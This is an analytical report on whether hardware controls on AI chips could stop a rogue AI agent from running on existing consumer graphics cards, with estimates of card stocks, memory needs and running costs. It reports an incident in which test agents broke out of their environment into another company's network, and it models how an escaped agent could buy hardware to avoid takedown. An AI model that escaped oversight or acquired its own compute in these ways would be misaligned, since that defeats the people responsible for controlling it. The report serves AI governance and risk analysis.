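# Existing consumer GPUs and the limits of hardware controls on AI chips

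## Hardware controls on AI chips and why a rogue AI might buy its own

Hardware controls on AI chips are functions, in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software stored on it), that let someone verify or restrict how or where an owner uses the chip. Researchers call them hardware-enabled mechanisms. The best-known proposals would have a chip prove its location, stop working without a current licence, or shut down on a remote command. Most of these proposals concern chips not yet made. Households, studios and offices already own a very large number of graphics cards without any such function, and many of those cards can run AI models. A rogue agent, meaning an AI system that acts and acquires resources outside the control of any person or organization, might buy some of them and run there. Whether controls on new chips could prevent this depends on how many old cards exist, what they can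 run, how long they last, and what counts as prevention.

### What the chips do

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel, such as working out the colors of millions of pixels in a game. GPUs also suit AI models, because a model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying and adding them.

Training sets those numbers. The developer feeds in text, measures how wrong the model's predictions are, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. When thousands of chips share the work, they must constantly exchange their adjustments, so the links between chips matter about as much as the chips themselves. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, put the typical number of chips used to train a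 leading model at more than 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 data-center chips.

Running a finished model, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it. The weights stay fixed, and the machine needs enough memory to hold them. It reads all or a large part of them for each word or part of a word it produces. Memory size determines which models fit on a card, and memory bandwidth (how fast the chip can read its memory) largely determines how quickly they run. An owner can split a model that is too big for one card across several. A rogue agent that already has its weights needs only inference to keep running.

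NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, sells three kinds: gaming cards, workstation cards, and data-center chips. Gaming and workstation cards are sold through ordinary retail channels and are together called "consumer cards". Data-center chips are a separate business.

| | Gaming card | Workstation card | Data-center chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current top model | GeForce RTX 5090 | RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Rubin |
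| Memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.8 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| Link to other chips | Standard PCIe slot | Standard PCIe slot | NVLink at 3 TB/s, 72 chips to a rack |
| Price | About $5,000 (September 2026) | $6,799 for the previous top model at its 2022 launch | About $55,000, in racks costing about $7.8 million |
| Typical buyers | Gamers, video and image makers | Designers, engineers, data scientists | AI labs, cloud companies |

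The three differ most in how they connect to other chips. According to NVIDIA, a Rubin rack joins its 72 chips through NVLink, a dedicated connection that lets them work almost as one machine. The specifications in NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* show that the gaming card doesn't support NVLink, so it has to use the computer's general-purpose PCIe slot, which is far slower. The slower connection is a serious handicap for training a large model, but a much smaller one for running a model that fits on one or two cards. The workstation card uses the same kind of slot, though NVIDIA offers a version that allows four in one machine, for a total of 384 GB of memory. Its NVIDIA data sheet lists the same memory bandwidth as Puget Systems' *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Video Card* does for the gaming card, so the extra money buys mostly memory capacity rather than speed.

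Graphics card prices have risen quickly. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* found in September 2026 that the cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost two and a half times its launch price of $1,999. In early November, TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reported a 35% rise across graphics cards in three months. The most reliable prices for workstation cards are older. CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils Blackwell RTX PRO GPUs with up to 96GB VRAM* lists launch prices of $1,250 to $6,799 for the previous generation. The Rubin prices are Morgan Stanley estimates reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*.

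Even after the price increases, the gaming card is a reasonable deal for someone who mainly wants memory. At $5,000, it costs about $156 per gigabyte, compared with about $376 for the Rubin rack, although the rack's price includes processors, storage and networking, and the gaming card still needs a computer around it. The rack also offers more speed and fast links, but the minimum purchase is much smaller with gaming cards and attracts no attention.

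### What the three controls are for

Location verification checks where a chip is, usually by timing its authenticated reply to a server at a known place. Its main purpose is to show an exporter or a government that a chip has not ended up in a prohibited country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, says the check need not reveal the chip's precise position or what its owner is computing.

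An operating licence is a signed permission that expires, and a chip without a valid one stops working or slows down. Licensing makes smuggled or misused chips lose their value and gives the issuer leverage at each renewal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests tying renewal to reports of the chip's activity or location, or to compliance with limits set on the chip.

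An off-switch remotely disables a chip after it has left the seller, either by command or by withholding a licence renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this kind of licensing as a "pause button" that governments could use to halt large-scale AI development.

### Why policymakers like hardware, and whom they had in mind

O'Gara and colleagues base their case for hardware controls partly on the fact that a chip is a physical object that only one party can possess at a time, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and send around the world. They also point to how few companies the chip supply depends on: TSMC fabricates the leading chips, NVIDIA designs most of them, and ASML and a few others supply the manufacturing equipment. A rule that binds a handful of firms in the United States and allied countries therefore covers most of the world's supply.

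Treaty designers also want hardware controls to help verify compliance. An inspector at a uranium enrichment plant can measure the enrichment level, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an inspector walking through a data center would find no physical trace that distinguishes a permitted computation from a forbidden one. The chip is therefore the natural place to collect that evidence.

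Current export controls have also drawn criticism. US officials have no reliable way to know who holds a chip after export, so, as CNAS complains, they restrict whole categories of product regardless of the user. Enforcement relies on a list of banned buyers, which a smuggler can evade by setting up a new shell company for a few thousand dollars. In one case the paper describes, a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A working location check would have exposed the move to China. Similar hardware controls are already in use. iPhones use hardware security to block unauthorized software, and some chip firms sell licences that let them deactivate particular features remotely.

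A less obvious advantage of the controls is that they could leave ordinary people unaffected. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. That is a good argument for controls on data-center chips, but a weaker one for extending them to the cards in gaming computers.

Most of these proposals are aimed at smugglers or states. CNAS defines hardware-enabled mechanisms as components of data-center hardware and lists detecting smuggling into China first among their uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) justifies location tracking as a way to enforce export controls and treaty compliance. O'Gara and colleagues do mention AI systems that seek power against their developers' intentions, but they propose monitoring the few companies that train the most capable models. They say governing those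 companies is more feasible and desirable than governing the many smaller users of AI hardware. Their paper mentions consumer cards mainly because some customers have connected large numbers of them for training, in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service.

The choice of adversary affects how the controls should be designed. A smuggler moves chips across a border, and a state breaking a treaty needs tens of thousands of them in one project. A rogue agent might need only a few, of any age, in any country. If its cards are in an office in Ohio, a check that they are not in China will always pass. A licence or an off-switch could in principle still stop them, but only if the cards have one and somebody knows which cards to refuse. Most existing cards have neither mechanism. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes this gap in current hardware, and adds that nobody can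 close it later without suitable firmware already in place and that it will last as long as existing, working cards remain useful.

### An agent with no landlord

Who can stop an AI agent depends on where its model runs. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, contrasts an agent that reaches a model through a company's online interface with one that runs its own weights. An agent using a company's interface can work from a laptop, and the company can stop it by closing the account. An agent running its own weights, whether they were stolen or came from an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), doesn't depend on a model company, but it must find machines powerful enough to run on.

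In a recent incident, AI agents being tested at OpenAI exploited flaws in their testing environment, reached the open internet and got into the network of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge or approval. Hyperdimensional's September 2026 essay *on the loose* explains that the agents' weights never left OpenAI's own computers. Someone could therefore have cut the power as a last resort. The agents didn't try to copy themselves or find other machines, so the incident is evidence that agents can escape supervision, but not that any has tried to set up on its own hardware.

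The obvious place for an escaped agent to go is a cloud provider. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, work through what it would need there. It must first pay its way, which they write as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

where the left side is expected revenue over some period and the right side adds up the costs of running the model, outside tools, server rental, payment fees and failed attempts. An agent that meets this condition can still die in an afternoon, because it depends on a particular host or on an account that requires proof of identity. Money in its wallet does not help if the provider shuts the machine down. Their answer to the problem is copying: the agent's line survives if it starts new copies faster than others take them down, or λ_spawn > λ_takedown.

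Buying hardware lowers both sides of that inequality. The takedown rate falls because an agent running on its own cards has no cloud provider that can refuse its business, ask who it is, or close a hundred accounts at once. Taking it down requires finding the building, or persuading an electricity or internet company to act against an address. The spawning rate also falls, probably by a lot, because a new cloud copy can start in minutes, whereas a card has to be shipped and then plugged in by someone who has been paid or deceived. Owning hardware therefore seems more useful for surviving takedown attempts than for multiplying fast.

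Buying a GPU also replaces rent with a large upfront payment. An RTX 5090 drawing its full 575 watts all year uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours, or roughly $750 of electricity at 15 cents each. If the card costs $5,000 and lasts four years, the total is about $2,000 a year, excluding the rest of the computer. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that earned about $200 in a week by mass-producing blog posts. Ten weeks at that rate would cover the card's annual cost, though a model small enough to run on it might not earn as much, and the income might not last.

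Estimates of how soon self-sustaining AI agents will arrive differ. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues called them a near-term possibility but thought that unreliability over long tasks still held them back. By September, a Hyperdimensional essay judged that the best current systems might already have the required abilities, and called the arrival of such agents inevitable. That claim goes further than the evidence supports, but the case for planning ahead doesn't depend on it. The essay also argues that the need to find and pay for computation is the only limit on AI replication that comes from the technology itself, so any other limit has to come from people.

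### Three meanings of "closing" the route

The purchased-hardware route is for a rogue AI to run on machines it buys, rather than ones it rents or hacks. People who ask whether chip controls could close this route may have quite different outcomes in mind.

The strict standard is that no rogue agent can run on bought cards at all, so a single forgotten workstation can be enough to break it. Controls on new chips could meet this standard only after every capable card in the uncontrolled stock (working cards made without controls) had failed, become useless for running agents or moved out of their reach. It is the right standard for someone who believes that one agent on a few cards could cause a catastrophe.

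**The supply of uncontrolled cards limits how many copies can run.** Suppose S uncontrolled cards still work, agents can get hold of a fraction f of them, and each running copy needs k cards. Then at most f × S / k copies can run at once. For illustration, if there are a million such cards, agents can get 1% of them, and each copy needs four, the ceiling is 2,500 copies. If every new card has working controls, S can only fall, but k may fall too. CNAS observes that the hardware needed to develop a given dangerous capability shrinks as algorithms improve. If the same is true of the hardware needed to run it, the remaining cards could support more agents even as their number falls.

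**Their share of world computing power keeps shrinking.** This is the easiest of the three to reach, since it can happen even if no old cards break. If agents hold a fixed amount of computing power while the world's total doubles every year, their share falls to one thirty-second in five years. On NVIDIA's figures for peak 4-bit arithmetic, one new 100-megawatt data center full of Rubin chips matches about 600,000 RTX 5090s. A falling share is reassuring if the danger is that rogue agents outcompete everyone else, and if defenders use their own growing share. It matters less for an attack that needs a fixed amount of computation, because the agents keep that amount however much others build. The share can also fall while the agents multiply. If their computing power grows by half each year and the world's doubles, their share drops by a quarter annually, even though they have more computing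 power than the year before.

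## Counting the graphics cards already in use

Between 160 and 280 million desktop graphics cards probably still work, and about 5 to 10 million of them have at least 24 GB of memory. Both estimates are rough because they combine shipment figures, an assumption about how long cards last, and a survey of gamers. The often-cited figure of "hundreds of millions" of GPUs in private hands is about right for separate graphics chips of every size and age, but far too high for cards that could hold a fairly large AI model.

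### Boards shipped each quarter

Shipment figures usually come from Jon Peddie Research, a market-research firm. It counts "add-in boards", which are separate cards with their own GPU and memory. A 2021 release from the firm, reposted by TechPowerUp, lists their uses in desktop PCs, workstations, servers, rendering and mining farms, and scientific instruments. The count therefore includes workstation cards as well as gaming cards, but the firm's free releases don't separate the two.

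Peddie reported shipments of 12.5 million graphics boards in the second quarter of 2026 and forecast an installed base of 193 million by 2030 (*Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*). That was the most shipped in a quarter since early 2022, when shipments reached 13.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Desktop graphics card shipments hit four-year high of 12.5 million*. Shipments then fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter (Peddie, 2026, *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*), when they normally rise by 13.6%. Peddie attributes the fall to expensive memory and to buyers having upgraded early to avoid higher prices (2026, *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise*).

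Some of these figures conflict. Peddie's *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter* gave first-quarter shipments as 11.8 million. If that is right, the second-quarter rise to 12.5 million was 5.9%, as Tom's Hardware also reports, not the stated 10%. For the third quarter, Peddie's *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (2026) reported a 4% fall in desktop boards, a week before the other release put the fall at 9.9%. PC Gamer's *The latest market data shows GPU shipments are holding up for now* (2026) adds that Peddie's firm revised AMD's shipments for late 2025 upward by 400,000, raising AMD's market share from 5% to 8%. The firm had also once counted Intel data-center chips as gaming GPUs.

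Shipment figures also differ from sales figures. PC Gamer, citing the website 3DCenter, notes that they measure deliveries to the companies that make the cards, and those companies may have been stockpiling before memory became scarcer. Some of the boards in the early 2026 figures could have sat in warehouses for months. This matters fairly little for an estimate of the whole stock. Even if the firm overcounted by a million boards every quarter, the error would be about 10%, much smaller than the uncertainty about how long cards last.

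### A forecast that keeps changing

The 193 million figure is a forecast for 2030, not an estimate of the number in use today, and the firm has changed its forecast in every report that includes one.

| Report for | Boards shipped | Forecast yearly change in shipments | Forecast installed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 8.1 million | −6.0% | 119 million by 2028 |
| Q2 2025 | 11.6 million | −5.4% | 163 million by 2028 |
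| Q3 2025 | 12.0 million | −0.7% | 152 million by 2029 |
| Q4 2025 | 11.5 million | −5.9% | 172 million by 2029 |
| Q1 2026 | 11.8 million | −3.3% | 183 million by 2029 |
| Q2 2026 | 12.5 million | −2.5% | 193 million by 2030 |
| Q3 2026 | 11.2 million | −9.1% | Only in the paid report |

The largest change came early. The forecast of 119 million appears in *Q3'24 PC Graphics AiB Shipments Decreased 14.5% Compared to the Last Quarter*, a release reposted by GFreeman. Three quarters later the firm expected 163 million for the same year, 37% more, according to I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025).

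The later changes are odder because the forecast stock moved in the opposite direction from the outlook for shipments. In Peddie's *Global add-in board market* (2025), the outlook for shipments was much better, yet the forecast stock fell by 11 million despite having an extra year to grow. In the next release, carried in I-Connect007's *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026), the outlook for shipments worsened again and the forecast stock rose by 20 million. Higher shipments should normally mean a larger stock, so the firm may also have been changing its assumptions about how long owners keep their cards.

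The firm now publishes its installed-base figure in a report that costs $3,000, but its free third-quarter release forecasts shipments of 33.6 million in 2028. That is about 8 million fewer than its earlier forecast of a 2.5% annual decline implied. The 193 million figure is therefore probably out of date and, on the firm's own assumptions, too high.

### Estimating today's stock

A simple estimate multiplies two numbers:

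working cards ≈ cards shipped per year × years that a card keeps working

Peddie puts shipments in 2025 at 44.8 million cards. Shipments were slower in 2024, when 8.1 million cards shipped in the third quarter, a rate of about 32 million a year, and faster in 2021 and early 2022. If 40 million cards ship in a typical year, 160 million are in use if cards last four years, and 280 million if they last seven.

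The low end is close to what the firm seems to assume. If shipments fell by 2.5% a year from 44.8 million, manufacturers would ship about 208 million boards from 2026 through 2030. The firm expected only 193 million to exist at the end of that period, so it must be counting the average card for less than five years.

That seems too short for a count of cards that still work. In January 2026, 5.3% of the machines in a large survey of gamers still had GPUs from NVIDIA's GTX 10 series, which came out in 2016 and 2017. Other old cards are in drawers or second-hand shops. A market researcher has little reason to count those, but they matter here because an agent could buy them. For the same reason, seven years isn't a firm limit, though most of the oldest cards have too little memory to be of much use for AI.

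### GPUs outside the board count

In *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*, Peddie forecast an installed base of 3 billion PC GPUs by 2029. That figure is much larger than the number of graphics cards because most PC GPUs are integrated graphics, small GPUs that share a chip with the computer's main processor and use its memory. Graphics cards, or add-in boards, made up 11.2 million of the 72.8 million PC GPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, about 15%.

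The 3 billion figure also counts many computers twice, since a gaming PC often has integrated graphics as well as a card. Peddie puts the current ratio at 118 GPUs for every 100 PCs, so 3 billion GPUs would mean about 2.5 billion computers. He expects 12% of PCs to have a discrete GPU, which is one separate from the processor. If that percentage applies to all the computers in use, about 300 million of them, including notebooks, have one.

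Notebook GPUs are the largest group that the board count omits. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates that about 20 million discrete GPUs were sold in the second quarter of 2026. Subtracting 12.5 million desktop boards leaves 7.5 million, nearly all of them in notebooks. If the same proportion held for the whole stock, notebooks would add 60% to the board count, for a total of roughly 260 to 450 million discrete GPUs. A notebook chip is a worse purchase for a rogue agent than a desktop board, because it comes with a screen, a battery and weak cooling, and the most common ones have only 8 GB of memory.

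Recent Macs are a more serious omission. Their processor and GPU share one pool of memory, so a well-equipped Mac can give its GPU more memory than any gaming card has. Some newer PCs work the same way. These machines contain no graphics card, and gaming surveys cover Macs poorly because few people buy one for games. The estimate for cards is therefore lower than the number of machines that an agent could buy and run on.

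### Sorting the cards by memory

For running AI models, the number of cards with 16, 24 or 32 GB of memory matters more than the total number of cards. The best public evidence is a monthly survey by Valve, the company that runs the game store Steam. According to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*, users choose whether to take part, and Valve publishes percentages rather than numbers of machines.

Valve's figures for graphics memory are unreliable. The share of machines with 16 GB jumped from 8.7% in December 2025 to 14.6% in January 2026 (Steam, 2026). It was 25.9% in July and 17.1% in November (HardverFokusz.hu, *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya*, 2026). Gamers can't have bought and discarded cards that quickly. Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, thinks the November swings look like a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory.

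Shared memory is probably part of the problem. Lilly (2026), in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story*, suspects that July's 16 GB figure came largely from integrated graphics, because the most popular cards on Steam have 8 or 12 GB. Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* reports that the 64 GB category grew by half a percentage point that month, although no gaming card has 64 GB. Valve had acknowledged faulty memory readings earlier in the year. According to Notebookcheck, Valve's fix makes Steam report only the GPU with the most memory in each machine, which leaves out any second card.

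The mix of GPUs on Steam also differs from the mix in shops. NVIDIA had about 89% of board shipments in the third quarter, according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*, but only 72.3% of the GPUs in the November survey, according to Judd. Much of the gap must come from integrated graphics, which AMD and Intel supply with their processors. The survey sample also shifts. The share of users with Steam set to English fell by 2.2 percentage points in January alone.

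Model names are a better guide than the memory readings, since each model has a known amount of memory. The full January results from Steam list three desktop cards with 24 GB: NVIDIA's RTX 4090 and RTX 3090, and AMD's RX 7900 XTX. Together they were in 1.65% of machines, but the memory readings show 24 GB in 3.85%. The RTX 5090, the only 32 GB card listed, was in 0.37% of machines, but the memory readings show 32 GB in 0.87%.

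To turn these shares into numbers of cards, the notebooks and integrated graphics have to come out. Desktop cards were the listed GPU in roughly two-thirds of the machines, so a model's share of desktop cards is about 1.5 times its share of all machines. For the 24 GB cards:

1.65% × 1.5 ≈ 2.5% of desktop cards

2.5% × 160 million ≈ 4 million, and 2.5% × 280 million ≈ 7 million

The same method gives the last column below.

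| Memory | Steam's memory reading, November 2026 | Share of machines by desktop model, January 2026 | Estimated desktop cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | 35.0% | 18–27% | 43–112 million |
| 12 GB | 20.8% | 13% | 32–55 million |
| 16 GB | 17.1% | 7–11% | 17–47 million |
| 24 GB | 2.3% | 1.65% | 4–7 million |
| 32 GB | 0.9% (January) | 0.37% | 0.9–1.6 million |

The ranges for 8 and 16 GB are especially wide because some popular models come in both sizes. For example, Lilly points out that Steam counts the two versions of the RTX 5060 Ti together.

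Adding up the last two rows gives about 5 to 8.5 million cards with 24 GB or more. The true number could be somewhat higher. Shops have been selling RTX 5090s for most of a year, since January, Steam doesn't list rare models separately, and people who put several large cards in one computer tend to be interested in AI rather than games. Workstation cards, with up to 96 GB, hardly appear in a gaming survey. But cards in offices and drawers probably have less memory than the ones gamers use, which would make the estimate too high. A range of 5 to 10 million seems reasonable, though it could be wrong by a factor of two.

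About 22 to 55 million cards have at least 16 GB of memory. The number of useful cards could therefore be closer to 5 million or to 50 million, depending more on how much memory a capable agent needs than on how many cards exist.

### Compared with data centers

Peddie estimates that 3.75 million data-center GPUs shipped in the third quarter of 2026, which the PC figures don't include. This was 29% more than in the second quarter, after increases of 11.5% and 18.6% in the two quarters before. Working backward, the last four quarters come to

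3.75 + 2.91 + 2.61 + 2.20 ≈ 11.5 million data-center GPUs.

That is already more than the estimated number of consumer cards with 24 GB or more, and each data-center chip is much faster: Rubin has a memory bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, against 1.8 TB/s for the RTX 5090. Many of the data-center chips shipped over the year were older or smaller than Rubin, so suppose that they averaged half its bandwidth. Suppose also, generously, that every consumer card with 24 GB or more is as fast as an RTX 5090. Then:

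consumer cards: 5 to 10 million × 1.8 TB/s = 9 to 18 million TB/s

data-center GPUs: 11.5 million × 9.6 TB/s ≈ 110 million TB/s

The large consumer cards would have about 8% to 16% of the bandwidth of one year's data-center GPUs. If those data-center GPUs averaged only a quarter of Rubin's bandwidth, the share would double. But the comparison leaves out all data-center GPUs from earlier years and the AI chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the consumer cards' share of the world total is probably well under a tenth.

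The cards are further behind in arithmetic speed, which matters more for training. Matching one 100-megawatt Rubin data center would take about 600,000 RTX 5090s, so even if all 5 to 10 million cards performed like a 5090, they would equal only 8 to 17 such data centers.

If the average desktop card had a fifth of the RTX 5090's memory bandwidth, all 160 to 280 million cards, including the smaller ones, would together have 58 to 101 million TB/s. That is between half and nine-tenths of the total for the year's data-center GPUs. Nobody could use the desktop cards as one machine, since they sit in separate homes and offices behind ordinary internet connections, but an agent that fits on one or two cards doesn't need them to work together.

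The old cards already look like a minor share of world computing power, and data-center shipments are growing while board shipments fall. The limit on the number of copies is much less reassuring. If agents could get 1% of the cards with 24 GB or more, and each copy needed four, they could run at most 12,500 to 25,000 copies. They would first have to buy 50,000 to 100,000 cards, which would cost $250 million to $500 million at the RTX 5090's current price of about $5,000, or $50 million to $100 million even at $1,000 for an old card. A lack of money would therefore stop a rogue agent that started with little long before the supply of cards did.

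## Estimating what AI the existing cards can run

A single gaming card with 24 GB of memory can run a model of nearly 30 billion parameters. Such a model scores about as well on common tests as the best models did roughly a year earlier. The strongest open-weight models need 20 to 60 such cards. Training a new leading model on home cards is far from feasible, though adapting an existing model is much easier.

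### Memory

The memory that a model's weights take up is

memory for weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

where dividing by 8 turns bits into bytes. Developers often release models with 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each weight to 4 bits, which engineers call quantization, cuts the memory to a quarter at some cost in quality. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs 30 × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 GB, so its weights fit on a 24 GB card with 9 GB to spare.

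The model needs that spare memory for its KV cache, which stores intermediate results for all the text it is working on and grows with the length of the text. *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, allows about 7 GB for the cache at 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 2 GB for other software. It also counts 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical of 4-bit models in practice, instead of 0.5. On those assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and about 40 billion on the 32 GB RTX 5090. The 30-billion-parameter model is slightly too big for the 24 GB card unless it works with shorter texts or a more compact cache.

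Longer texts reduce the limit a lot. Epoch estimated that the cache takes about 16 GB for 20,000 tokens, which was already the average answer length for some reasoning models. That would leave room for only about 11 billion parameters on a 24 GB card and 25 billion on an RTX 5090. These figures are pessimistic because engineers can shrink the cache, but an agent that works for days has to keep track of much more text than a chatbot answering one question.

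A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter needs 500 GB for its weights, which takes at least 21 cards with 24 GB each (500 ÷ 24 = 20.8). If the weights take 0.54 bytes per parameter and software uses 2 GB on every card, the minimum rises to 25 cards. Neither estimate includes memory for a cache.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, at 1.1 trillion parameters. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) puts Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion. The table gives the fewest cards that could hold each model's weights at 4 bits, not counting the extra memory needed to run the model. The last two columns are for RTX 5090s at $5,000 and 575 watts each.

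| Model | Weights | 24 GB cards | 32 GB cards | 96 GB cards | Price of the 32 GB cards | Full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 15 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 | $5,000 | 0.6 kW |
| 1 trillion parameters | 500 GB | 21 | 16 | 6 | $80,000 | 9 kW |
| Amazon Ergo | 550 GB | 23 | 18 | 6 | $90,000 | 10 kW |
| Kimi K3 | 1,400 GB | 59 | 44 | 15 | $220,000 | 25 kW |

An agent without much money would struggle to go from one card to 18. At $200 a week, the blog-writing agent mentioned earlier would need almost nine years to pay for Ergo's cards. Old 24 GB cards would be cheaper, with a set of 23 costing perhaps $23,000 if they sold for $1,000 each. Running 18 RTX 5090s at full load for a year would use about as much electricity as eight average American homes, which would cost roughly $13,500 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

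### Speed

To produce each token, the card has to read the weights from its memory, so

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An RTX 5090 can read 1,800 GB per second, which gives a ceiling of 1,800 ÷ 15 = 120 tokens per second for the 30-billion-parameter model. The older RTX 4090 reads about 1,000 GB per second and has a ceiling of 67.

Real speeds are lower than the formula allows. Intelligibberish (2026), an unsigned website whose figures are only a rough guide, lists 30 to 40 tokens per second for a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090, about half the formula's limit. At 30 tokens per second, the card generates 2.6 million tokens a day using less than $2 of electricity. That is slow for a company serving customers but plenty for one agent running continuously.

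Many recent models are sparse, which means they use only some of their weights for each token. The card still has to hold all the weights, but it reads far fewer per token. Intelligibberish gives 100 to 120 tokens per second for a model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion per token. The formula would allow over 600, so work other than reading weights must take up most of the time.

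The ceiling also applies to a single stream of text. A card can read a weight once and use it for several streams, so one card could run several instances of the same agent if it had enough working space. The earlier sections' ceiling on copies assumed at least one card per copy, so it could be too low for small models.

With several cards, the speed depends on how the owner divides the model. The simplest way is to split up the model's layers, the steps each token passes through in order, among the cards. The cards then work one at a time, so adding more provides memory without speeding up a single stream. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters per token, or 27.5 GB at 4 bits, which gives a ceiling of about 65 tokens per second on RTX 5090s. A trillion-parameter model that used all its weights for every token would be limited to fewer than four.

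Slow links cause little delay in this arrangement because each card passes on only a small result. In a model 8,192 numbers wide, that result is about 16 kilobytes per token, which an ordinary slot inside a computer can transfer in a few millionths of a second. Splitting every layer across all the cards would be faster, but the cards would have to exchange results many times per token. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agora* that data centers keep this kind of division within groups of chips that have the fastest links.

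Distance between cards is a bigger problem. Avraham and colleagues put the delay between computers on the public internet at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. If 23 cards sat in 23 different homes and each transfer took 50 milliseconds, the transfers alone would take more than a second per token. A large model therefore runs well only if its cards are close together, and dozens of cards in one place use enough electricity to be noticeable. A small model running on one card avoids both the delay and the noticeable electricity use.

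### One card and a small agent

In the Epoch study, Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson also estimated how good a model that runs on one card can be. They limited model size to 28 billion parameters while the RTX 4090 was NVIDIA's top gaming card, and to 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. They collected published scores for the best open models under the limit, fitted a trend line to the top scores over time, and did the same for the leading models of any size. The lag is the average distance between the two lines.

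| Test | What it measures | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of many tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena | Users' votes between pairs of answers | 12.4 months |

The three shorter lags are weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests. The longest lag is on LM Arena, the only measure based on people's preferences, which suggests that small models' test scores overstate how useful they are. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models than large ones for particular benchmarks. However, small models were catching up on LM Arena, gaining 125 points a year against 80 for the leading models.

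Epoch also took its scores from published evaluations instead of testing compressed models on a gaming card, so the models could do worse in practice. Scores can depend heavily on how a model is set up. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which one model's GPQA-Diamond score ranged from about 0% to 85% depending on which company ran it.

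There seems to be no newer edition of the study, as none appears in *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its research up to late 2026. Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, allows a rough check. Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scored 144.9. In Epoch's record of the frontier, the leading model with the nearest score is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reached 144.6 in March 2025. The lag is therefore about 11 months, near the long end of the 2025 range. This is only one model, and given the uncertainty in its score, the lag could be anywhere from half a year to a year and a half.

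One forecast implies a longer delay. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted that a future model as capable as GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, would fit on one RTX 5090 in about 18 months. He called that estimate conservative. GLM 5.2 was already behind the best closed models, so if he is right, the lag between those models and what one RTX 5090 can run could be closer to two years.

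A model a year behind the leading ones is still capable, because the leading models of late 2025 could already write software and use a computer. Some small models also do well on practical tests. Intelligibberish lists a score of 77.2% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in existing software. Card owners can also use the programs that turn a model into an agent. Ríos and colleagues note that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run with local models.

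One card is probably enough for an agent that does useful work and could cause some harm. It is still an open question whether such an agent could sustain itself for months, and none of these results shows that it could. Fixing a bug has a clear goal and an end, while a rogue agent would have to find paid work, deal with customers and banks, notice its own mistakes, and keep track of everything it had done. Small errors that hardly affect a benchmark score could make it fail over thousands of steps, and recovery would be harder because it could keep only a limited amount of text in memory.

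### Dozens of cards and a frontier-size model

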